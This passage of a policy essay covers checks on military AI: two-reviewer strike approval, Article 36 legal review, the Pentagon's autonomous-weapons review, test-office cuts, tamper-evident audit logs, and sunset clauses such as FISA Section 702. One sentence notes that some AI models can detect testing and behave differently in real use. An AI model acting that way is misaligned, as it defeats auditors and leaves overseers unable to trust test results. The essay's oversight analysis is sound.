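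Finally, both checkers may work for the same commander. Hart and Goldwater found wide agreement among their interviewees that those who judge whether the country is under attack should be separate from those who decide how to respond, though they noted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. The same reasoning applies to a targeting cell. If one officer sets the daily number of strikes and writes both reviewers' performance reports, the reviewers have the same reason to approve strikes. At least one reviewer should report elsewhere, such as to a legal office or a civilian-harm team.

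### Which decisions can wait

Two checks are most justified when an action is irreversible and delay does little harm, most clearly in planned strikes on buildings. The building will usually still be there the next day, so wrongly holding back one real target in ten does limited damage, while wrongly approving a strike can kill a classroom of children. If 1,000 targets each get a ten-minute review, adding a second would raise the total work from 167 to 333 hours, which 42 analysts could finish in one shift.

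Detention and watch lists also belong here, because if the police can find a suspect today, they can generally find that suspect next week. So do cyber attacks that a team has spent months preparing, and the influence material that Solomon wants a board to approve. Police chasing an armed man through a station have a better claim to an exception, but the EU's waiver is much broader than that case requires.

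Nuclear retaliation is a harder case for dual validation, because minutes matter and missing an attack would be catastrophic. But a country that misses the warning can still retaliate if some of its weapons survive, for example on submarines, whereas nobody can recall a missile launched by mistake. This favours waiting for a second sensor to confirm the attack, and gives countries a reason to build forces that could still retaliate after waiting. Leaders' pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions are not enough, because a person can still act on one bad sensor.

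A ship's crew has no time for a second check when its gun must fire at an incoming missile, so the crew has to confirm beforehand, from another source, that no friendly aircraft are near.

Some steps need only one warning because people can undo them. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent to start the bombers' engines in June 1980 before anyone had confirmed the warning, because the crews could switch them off again. But an opponent may notice such a step and respond with an alert of its own. When reporters asked Pentagon officials at the time whether Soviet officers might do this, one official would not rule it out.

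If two reviewers must agree to a strike, either can prevent it by refusing. Either should also be able to stop it after launch, for as long as the weapon can still be called off. The force has to decide in advance who settles a disagreement. If the commander who asked for the strike can overrule an objection, the target has in effect passed only one check.

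## Mandatory audits: review before, during and after use

Two reviewers who rely on the same old database, or two models with the same blind spot, can agree on wrong targets for months. An audit gives someone who does not run the system a chance to notice the errors.

At least five kinds of review serve this purpose in military AI. They differ in what the reviewer sees, and even more in whether the reviewer can stop anything.

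| Review | Who does it | What they see | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a new weapon | Government or military lawyers | The design, the intended use, test results | In principle, since a state may not use an illegal weapon |
| Technical testing | The maker, the armed services, sometimes a separate test office | How the system performs in trials | Rarely; they report to the officials who decide |
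| Senior approval | Named officials | The design, the test results and the legal advice | Yes, by refusing |
| Inspection of records in use | Inspectors general, legislators' auditors | Logs, orders, contracts | Usually not; they recommend changes |
| Investigation after an incident | Officers chosen by the command, sometimes an outside body | Logs, wreckage, witnesses | Not the incident, but their findings can ground a system or start a prosecution |

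*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collected the views of lawyers, officers, engineers and campaigners, who wanted legal and technical audits to continue for as long as a system is in service. They also wanted a review after use to decide whether to adapt, revise or retire the system. The project chose its 47 participants, and their expert opinion doesn't show that such audits work.

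### Legal review: Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have found regular reviews in only a minority of them. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the Pentagon does legal reviews under its own policy.

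A lawyer can judge whether a rifle is lawful mostly from its design. A weapon that picks its own targets is harder to judge because its lawfulness depends on how often and where it makes mistakes. The lawyer therefore needs test data and may approve the weapon only for certain uses. For example, a drone could be lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful in a port full of ferries. If engineers later retrain the weapon's software, the legal review may no longer be valid.

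The article doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon. The duty's scope is also unclear. A state can argue that software that only recommends targets is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. But there is a good case for reviewing a system like Lavender as a method of warfare, because it may affect whom an army kills far more than a new rifle does.

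Article 36 covers the weapon and its normal or expected use. The commander's legal advisers assess beforehand whether a particular strike would be lawful, and investigators assess afterwards whether it was.

### The American senior review

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is stronger on paper than most audits because its reviewers can refuse approval. The steps below come from the 2023 text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may change them.

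1. **Decide whether the weapon needs the review.** Pentagon rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, made before development and again before fielding. A working group drawn from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff can advise on this if a service asks.
2. **Get approval to develop it.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design meets the directive's rules on human judgment and on the time and area of an attack, and that its targeting logic takes account of risks to anyone who isn't a target. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
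3. **Build and test it.** Testers try the weapon under realistic conditions and look for behaviour nobody expected.
4. **Get approval to field it.** The under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place, and the standard rises from plans to evidence. Trials must have shown that operators can exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. There must be a completed legal review, adequate training, and monitoring to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings or data.
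5. **Start again after a big change.** A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

"Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a military service can't avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental while using it in combat.

#### Exemptions

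The directive excuses four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
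- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

The Phalanx gun fits the exemption for defending ships. War on the Rocks, a security policy site, explains that forces have used such defences for decades and that existing reviews are, in theory, enough to make them safe. The record of these weapons also includes failures, which weakens the case for relying on existing reviews. Patriot, which belongs to the same family of automated defences, shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

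The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 text. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that much of the exemption's scope depends on the word "defending". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous gun for self-defence without senior approval. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could shoot at them as objects, although tanks usually have people inside.

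The 2023 revision also covers networked defences, whose supervisor may be elsewhere. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing a weapon to keep firing after it loses contact with its only supervisor. But the directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that regularly fired while no operator could contact it would have trouble meeting that definition.

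#### The waiver

Any one of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define "urgent", set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to announce it. A waiver removes the need for senior approval, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Some evidence about the weapon should therefore still exist, even if no senior official has had to judge it.

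#### Has the review ever stopped a weapon?

In 2019, when the policy was more than six years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Perhaps no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had granted waivers. Many of the most autonomous American projects were also still experiments, and Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, pointed out in 2023 that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase before formal development.

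Later answers were less informative. According to Human Rights Watch, campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, and an official replied that he could not comment on individual weapons. In November 2023, Bajak reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In December 2024, Congress ordered annual reports to its committees on the approval and deployment of such weapons through 2029. The Pentagon has not published a list of approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether any weapon has ever failed the review.

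In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the Washington think tank CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous". The list of requirements supports that description but shows little about how strictly officials apply them. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

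Commanders also want faster approvals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is meant to reform the slow process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Wanting speed is reasonable, since drones threaten troops daily. But many of these weapons would probably be exempt from senior review as base defences, which makes the ordinary approval process the main check on them.

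### What a record must hold

After a strike goes wrong, investigators need to know what the software produced, what that output was based on and what people did next. The Senate's draft defense bill would require records of the data and logic used to select targets. The table lists what those records would need to include in practice.

| Item | What to store | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
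| Model version | The exact software, its settings and its thresholds | Whether this was the version that testers approved |
| Inputs | Images, signals and database entries, with their sources and dates | Whether the intelligence was old or wrong |
| Output | The recommendation, any warnings, and which checks the software ran | What the operator had to go on |
| Confidence | The score shown on the screen | Whether high scores deserved trust |
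| Operator action | Who approved, changed or refused it, which files they opened, and why | Whether anyone looked at the evidence |
| Time | Synchronised times for every step | Whether the review took 20 seconds or ten minutes |

The list of checks matters because an empty warning box can mean either that the software compared the file with recent imagery and found no problem, or that it made no comparison. Staff at Central Command reportedly took the lack of a warning about the Minab school as reassurance.

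Confidence scores are useful only if someone compares them with results. If an auditor checks 200 recommendations that the software marked as 90 percent certain, about 20 should be wrong. If 60 are wrong, operators have been relying on scores that badly understate the risk. This comparison requires a record of the recommendations that people refused as well as those that led to a strike.

With the old model and the original inputs on file, investigators can also rerun the case. This partly makes up for the fact that nobody can read a neural network's reasoning from a log of its calculations. They can replace the old database entry with a correct one to see whether that changes the recommendation. If the software still recommends the building, they have to look for another cause. A language model may need several runs, since its answers can vary by chance.

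People who fear blame may edit a log. Engineers can make this easy to detect by adding to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the later codes stop matching. An office outside the unit should keep a copy of the latest code, because the unit could otherwise hide a change by recomputing the whole chain. This method doesn't detect a false reason that an officer entered originally.

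Some weapons, such as drones that dive into radars, destroy their own recorders on impact. They have to transmit their data beforehand, which they can't do if the enemy is jamming the link. The launcher can at least store the software version and the orders, but there may be no record of the last minutes of the flight. This is a reason to require more evidence before launch.

Parts of this already exist. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since September 2026 requires teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The instruction also requires them to keep monitoring how an AI capability performs once it is in operation. These requirements help show how engineers built a targeting program, but they do not create a record of what the program recommended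 on a given day.

Armed forces also have logbooks and after-action reviews, in which a unit goes over what it did and what went wrong. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, count these among the tools that could govern AI without a new treaty. They also point out that a defence ministry can write demands into its contracts that suppliers must meet to get the work. Such contracts are probably the easiest way to get a usable audit trail, because designing one into a system is much cheaper than adding it after an accident.

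### The Pentagon's test office

Laboratory testing establishes whether a weapon meets its specifications, while operational testing is meant to find out whether it will be useful in combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), stresses this distinction. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing of major weapons. Its head must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

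Congress created the office in 1983 because legislators worried that the armed services were testing their own weapons badly and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). One of the scandals behind the decision was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that used radar and a computer to aim and did poorly in its trials. The defense secretary cancelled the gun in 1985, after further tests monitored by the new office.

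The office approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until the office submits that report, but a bad report doesn't block production, and the office can't cancel a weapon itself. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 also has the office oversee standards for realistic tests, set rules for collecting data after fielding, and help decide when a changed system needs testing again.

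On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

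The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more programmes to cover, including some in fields they did not know well. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contract was stopped, and they had less secure space for classified work.

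A letter from members of Congress, which the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published in August, gives further figures from GAO's audit.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The last row, a simple division, is only a rough guide to the workload because it leaves out military staff and contractors and includes some civilians who do administrative work. It still shows that cutting the list by a third did not make up for cutting the posts by three-quarters. The budget fell by almost 80 percent, according to the letter, and the Pentagon has asked for a further cut in fiscal 2027.

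Weapons on the Pentagon's faster development route, called the middle tier, get even less attention from the office. In February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such projects. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires testing of autonomous weapons whether or not the office oversees them, but without that oversight the service that wants the weapon judges its own trials, much as it did before 1983.

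GAO's findings of higher risk rest largely on what the remaining staff told it, and they do not show that a faulty autonomous weapon has already reached troops. A smaller office might manage if it concentrated on the most dangerous programmes. But as of May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress an analysis to support the cuts, and it would need one to show which programmes can safely do without oversight.

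The public also has less information, because by 31 July 2026 all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The letter asked the Pentagon to restore them and argued that the law requires an unclassified version. The U.S. House of Representatives' defense bill text of 8 December 2026 has a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, so negotiators had evidently noticed both complaints.

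### How to audit a secret system

Secrecy affects who can do an audit and what they can say afterwards. Four kinds of auditor already work with secret programmes or could do so.

**Inspectors general** work inside government departments and have cleared staff and a legal right to see records. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine a targeting programme without waiting for an accident, and can publish a summary while keeping the details classified. The defense secretary may block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must be told when this happens. The inspector general can't order a unit to stop using a system.

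**Legislative committees** control funding, which inspectors general don't. A committee that dislikes what it hears in a closed session can cut a programme's funds or attach conditions to them. But its attention is limited, because a few dozen cleared staff have to follow a department that spends around a trillion dollars a year. They also depend heavily on what the department chooses to show them. GAO's auditors make up for some of this.

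**Cleared outside evaluators** bring expertise that governments often lack. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed much of the test office's raw data, so the office lost access to it when the Pentagon stopped the contract. Hiring outsiders adds people who can recognise a problem, but it also makes the audit depend on a contract that the department can end.

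**Company review boards** could examine how a vendor's customers use its AI. The most detailed plan is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind researcher wrote with Google in mind. Its board would have seven members: four from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one outsider, such as an expert in the law of war. The board would review contracts that might involve targeting or mass profiling before they are signed. It would have ten working days for each review and could extend that by another ten. Most other contracts would go ahead, and the board would audit a representative sample of them every year.

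Two or three board members would hold security clearances. They would read the secret material and give the others an unclassified summary of whether the use met the company's standards and why. If the rest of the board doubted a summary, a majority could send in another cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company, and compare the two accounts. This is a sensible safeguard, since most of the board would otherwise have to take a colleague's word. It would still need the government's cooperation, because officials may dispute what counts as an unclassified summary.

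Random sampling finds common problems more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a company has 200 low-risk contracts and the board audits 20 at random. If 40 of the 200 break the rules, the chance of finding at least one is about 99 percent. If only five do, it drops to 41 percent, and the board would have to audit 100 contracts to raise it to 97 percent. Reviewing every high-risk contract and sampling the rest is therefore better than sampling alone, as long as the company sorts its contracts by risk honestly. The plan assigns that sorting to the board's AI researchers, not the sales team.

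No company is known to have adopted the plan. By its own account, no major cloud provider has a comparable framework.

### Auditors who depend on the audited

An auditor who depends on the organisation under review for a budget, job or information has reasons to be lenient. The defense secretary removed most of the test office's staff with a two-page memo, even though the office had as much formal independence as American law usually gives such a body. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

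Defenders of audits can reply that independence is a matter of degree, and that even these cases show some of it working. GAO answers to Congress, so the Pentagon could not stop it from describing the damage to the test office. The practical lesson is to put at least one auditor outside the chain of command and to protect its funding as well as its title. Congress tried to protect the test office's funding in its fiscal 2026 defense act, which required the defense secretary to request "sufficient" money for the office to do its job. The members who wrote the August letter say the Pentagon is not meeting that requirement. A minimum number of staff, written into law, would be harder to evade than a requirement for "sufficient" funding.

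The company framework protects its board with publicity. Leaders could dissolve the board or cut its budget only after giving the company's AI employees 30 days' notice and telling them about any unresolved findings. This makes it difficult to close the board quietly, but it would do little against leaders who don't mind the embarrassment.

### Systems that change after approval

Soldiers may fight with a much later version of a weapon than the one officials approved. Engineers have to update the software because opponents change their camouflage, jamming and decoys, and Directive 3000.09 makes rapid reprogramming a condition of fielding. But each update can invalidate some earlier test results.

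The directive calls for testing after every change and another senior review after a substantial one. What counts as substantial is open to wide interpretation, and the service that owns the weapon makes the first judgment. A series of small updates could add up to a substantially different weapon without any one of them triggering a senior review.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the one officials approved, rather than with last week's. Engineers can keep a fixed set of difficult cases, such as ambulances, surrendering soldiers and decoys, and test every update against it automatically. The force can decide in advance that a new type of target, a new region or a set drop in the test score sends the weapon back for review. An expiry date on the approval would catch slow changes that set off none of these triggers. Automatic tests are practical for weekly updates, but someone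 outside the programme has to choose the cases, or the developers will tune the software to pass them.

### Tests unlike combat

Tests on a range don't include frightened civilians or a real enemy. Even if they reproduced combat perfectly, testers couldn't run enough trials to rule out rare failures. If a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After fifty such trials, that limit is about 6 percent. To show with the same confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is more than anyone will do with live missiles. Yet failure rates that small matter for a system like Patriot, because its radars have so many chances to err.

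Testing is still worthwhile, because finding a fault is much easier than proving that there are none. One trial in which a gun aims at the wrong object is enough to send it back to its designers. Simulation can supply large numbers of trials, although it only includes hazards that somebody thought to program. After that, a force can introduce the weapon gradually, first at sea or somewhere else with few civilians, and use what it learns in the next round of tests. An incident repository like the one in the Senate's draft would let the services learn from each other's near misses.

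Some AI models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use, so auditors should also compare test results with operational records.

### Reports without a veto

Most auditors can only write a report. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that this lack of power makes much of AI ethics ineffective against military misuse. They say ethics statements and impact assessments identify risks without giving anyone the authority to act on them. The paperwork can make things worse, because an organisation that has documented its concerns feels that it has dealt with them. They want institutions such as universities, funders and publishers to hold a protected veto over the transfer and deployment of research, with defined triggers and a right of appeal.

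The paper illustrates the argument with a simple model. If n organisations share responsibility for a project, and each additional one cooperates with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With six organisations and α = 0.95, this comes to about 13 percent. The formula expresses the worry that everyone can blame someone else. A veto raises the figure to 100 percent only by assumption, so the result is not evidence that vetoes work.

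The precedents are better evidence, though some are stronger than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors can report a violation but can't shut a reactor down, although the paper treats their inspections as a form of veto. North Korea expelled them in 2002. Biomedical research is a closer match, because an American hospital's ethics board can refuse permission for an experiment on people or suspend one that has begun.

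Britain gives reviewers a veto even in secret work. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally takes effect only after a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, approves it. In an urgent case the interception can start at once, but the warrant lapses unless a commissioner approves it within three working days. This is much stricter than the Pentagon's waiver, because an emergency delays the independent check by a few days rather than removing it.

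A veto can also do harm. A reviewer who blocks a useful defence may get soldiers killed, and nobody may ever know that the decision was wrong. People also have more reason to hide problems from an auditor who can halt their project than from one who can only advise. Whoever wants the weapon will try to control the reviewer's appointment, a danger of capture that Sahoo and colleagues admit. The company framework deliberately leaves out a veto over contracts, to make it tolerable to executives who would oppose it. The board would instead report each year how many times leaders had overruled it. That number would be hard to interpret by itself, since zero could mean that the company had behaved well or that the board had stopped objecting.

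Reports sometimes change decisions when they reach someone with the power and the will to act. The Sergeant York's test results went to a defense secretary who was willing to cancel the gun. Reports are therefore most useful when their readers control money, law or votes, and least useful when the only reader is the official who made the decision. Removing the test office's annual reports from public view weakened the office's only real means of influencing decisions.

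An auditor's power should depend on how much harm a delay would do. An independent body could reasonably hold a veto before a weapon enters service or police start using a tool to profile people, because a few weeks rarely matter at that stage. No auditor can examine a strike in the minutes available during a battle, so the audit has to come afterwards, with enough authority to suspend a system until someone fixes the fault.

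Even a rule weaker than a veto would improve on most current practice. A weapon could not enter service until the auditor had reported, and an official who wanted to go ahead despite a bad report would have to sign the decision, give reasons and send both to the legislature. The official could still be wrong, but there would be a record of the warning.

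## Sunset clauses: permissions that expire unless renewed

Officials can ignore a critical audit for as long as they keep the power it concerns. A sunset clause limits that time by setting a date when the power expires unless it is renewed. The date can apply to a whole law, one programme under a law, or a single system's licence to operate.

| What expires | Who must renew it | The day after, if nobody has |
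|---|---|---|
| A law | The legislature, usually with the head of state's signature | Agencies lose the power, apart from anything the transition rules keep alive |
| A programme | A court, a minister or a committee | The agency must stop the programme, but can apply again under the same law |
| A licence for one system | A named official | Staff must switch the system off |

Governments routinely license individual computer systems. In the United States, a senior official signs an "authorization to operate" for each system, traditionally for three years, and accepts the risk of running it. Unlike a weapon that disables itself after a set time, targeting software keeps working after its permission expires, so someone has to notice the date and act on it.

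A sunset clause does little if the person who holds the power also renews it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency declared by the president lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it for more than four decades.

A review date is weaker still. President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review its autonomous weapons policy every year, but if the Pentagon skips the review, the policy stays in force.

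### When a safeguard expires

Legislatures often fail to act, so it matters whether a sunset clause applies to a power or to a safeguard. When a power expires, the government can do less than before, but the expiry of a safeguard removes a limit on a power the government keeps. For example, the Pentagon's duty to report to Congress each year on its approvals of autonomous weapons runs only through 2029, but the weapons can stay in service after that.

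A single end date can remove a power and a safeguard together. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), an American law on spying, expired in June 2026 along with the rest of its chapter. The chapter included sections 703 and 704, which required a court order before the government could target an American abroad. Once existing orders run out, Americans abroad will depend for protection largely on an executive order that requires the attorney general to approve such targeting, and a president can rewrite that order alone.

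Drafters should therefore put end dates on powers but not on safeguards. Safeguards can also become outdated, but a review date suits them better because the protection stays in place if the review is missed.

### The argument for expiry

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that technology changes faster than law. When Congress wrote FISA in 1978, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories used email. Military AI changes much faster, and the Pentagon has orders to adopt new commercial models without delay, so a permission written for one model may soon cover a very different one. A fixed expiry date is a crude answer, since nobody can know years ahead when the technology will change. It guarantees only that legislators will have to review the permission at some point.

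The second premise is that expiry shifts the burden of proof to those who want the power. To repeal a permanent American law that the president wants to keep, opponents need two-thirds of each house to override his veto, which means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. To block the renewal of a temporary law, they need only 218 representatives, or 41 senators who refuse to end debate.

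Supporters also argue that renewal forces disclosure. Officials who need votes have a reason to answer questions, and legislators can demand figures or secret court opinions in exchange for their support, which gives them more leverage than anyone has over a permanent power.

Critics reply that a sunset clause can help a bad law pass, because doubtful legislators tell themselves it is only temporary. If they then renew the law every time, the clause has done harm.

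### Section 702

Section 702 let American intelligence agencies collect the emails, messages and calls of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the rules once a year. Messages that Americans sent to those foreigners ended up in the database too, and the FBI could usually search it for the Americans' names without a warrant. It isn't an AI law, but few security powers have faced so many well-documented renewal deadlines.

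| Date | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Created section 702 | December 2012 |
| December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Passed a short extension | January 2018 |
| January 2018 | Renewed it with a narrow warrant rule for the FBI | December 2023 |
| December 2023 | Extended it inside the defense bill | April 2024 |
| April 2024 | Renewed it with tighter rules on FBI searches | April 2026 |
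| April 2026 | Passed two short extensions | 12 June 2026 |
| June 2026 | Rejected another extension | None |

The early renewals are poor evidence that the sunset clause works. Before the 2012 vote, Senator Ron Wyden asked for a rough estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies had collected, and officials replied that they could not produce one. The Senate renewed the law anyway, by 73 votes to 23. Within six months, the public had learned far more about the programme from Edward Snowden's leak than from the renewal debate. Officials again declined to give an estimate in 2017, and Congress renewed the law again.

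The next renewal went better. In May 2023 the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had searched the database for racial justice protesters and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie, but the final law tightened the rules on who at the FBI could approve such searches. The official count of FBI searches about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024, though the count left out some searches that staff ran through a filtering tool.

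Congress also set a shorter term. Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that earlier renewal cycles had run for more than five years. Marquis thought the success of the 2024 reforms might lead Congress to extend the law without further changes.

#### The 2026 lapse

The Trump administration asked for another 18 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government spy powers will expire if Congress doesn’t act* (2026). Congress passed two short extensions instead. Defense One (2026) reports that senators agreed to the second, a 45-day extension, in exchange for the declassification of a secret court opinion within 15 days. Supporters of sunsets hope for this kind of bargain, but the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the government had published the opinion by 22 June, more than seven weeks after Congress passed the extension.

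Congress also held little real debate. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant rule, complained in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* that congressional leaders kept advancing bills that members could not amend.

The final dispute was partly over who would oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats turned against an extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, for the job, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that a procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June. Six days later the House rejected an extension by 198 votes to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, and one of them, Thomas Massie, said a warrant requirement would win Republican votes, according to DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew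 Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026). Trump named a candidate both parties preferred, but by then members were leaving for a recess, according to Newsday (2026).

Section 702 lapsed at midnight on 12 June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said this was probably its first meaningful lapse, because the Senate missed the 2024 deadline only briefly.

The law's expiration changed almost nothing at first. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, and the transition rules keep that approval and the orders to companies based on it in force until they expire. Companies also keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can hold a company in contempt if it refuses to obey. In 2008 the same court upheld old orders after an earlier surveillance law expired. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers still worried that companies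 would stop cooperating while they challenged the orders, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

The agencies' effective deadline is therefore March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court has lately approved a few hundred such orders a year, while section 702 covered hundreds of thousands of foreigners. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under section 702.

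Those nine months made it easier to vote no. Privacy groups, including EPIC in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), cited them to answer the warning that surveillance would "go dark" in June. The nine months also removed most of the pressure on either side to settle.

A week before the programme lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen who supported it asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November, after the midterm elections, Democratic supporters wanted to renew the programme before the new Congress sat. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they would use the annual defense bill to do so. Baratta expected the incoming Democratic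 majority to reform the programme if it got the chance. Both articles come from outlets critical of the surveillance, but Congress had already put the December 2023 extension in a defense bill.

### Section 215

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and spying investigations. It was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended or renewed it seven times between then and May 2011. The last time, President Obama was in France, and a machine copied his signature onto the bill minutes before the deadline.

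For most of that period the public did not know what Congress was renewing. From 2006 the surveillance court had secretly interpreted section 215 to let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. Before the later votes, the need for renewal forced the executive branch to disclose this, but only to members of Congress in classified briefing papers, and in 2011 the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee did not pass that year's paper on to the rest of the House.

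The sunset clause became useful after Snowden's leak. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its defenders could not just wait for the anger to pass. In May, an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the bulk collection of phone records. The section lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection.

A smaller phone-records programme replaced the old one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reported in February 2020 that the new programme had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. The National Security Agency had already shut the programme down. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, but the House gave up after Trump threatened a veto. The FBI could still use the old power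 in investigations that had begun before the lapse. More than five years later, Congress had not restored the section.

No public evidence connects the lapse to an attack. That is weak evidence that the power was unnecessary, because the FBI has other ways to get records, but it shows that a security power can expire without an obvious disaster.

### The French video trial

France set an expiry date for an AI system from the start. A May 2023 law, written mainly for the 2024 Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators run software on surveillance cameras at large events until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and sudden crowd movements. The law banned face recognition and required an evaluation.

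An independent committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, delivered that evaluation in January 2025. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas and poor at several other tasks. At the national railway's sites, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 percent were false alarms and only 21 alerts were useful. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), an opposition deputy later read parts of the report aloud, including its finding that results for crowd movements were "still uncertain". The deputy added that the results had not been easy to obtain.

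Parliament still tried to extend the trial by two years in spring 2025, through a bill on transport security, but France's Constitutional Council struck out the extension. According to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, the Council did so because the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, to the original bill. The US Congress has no such rule, so it can renew a surveillance law through a defense bill.

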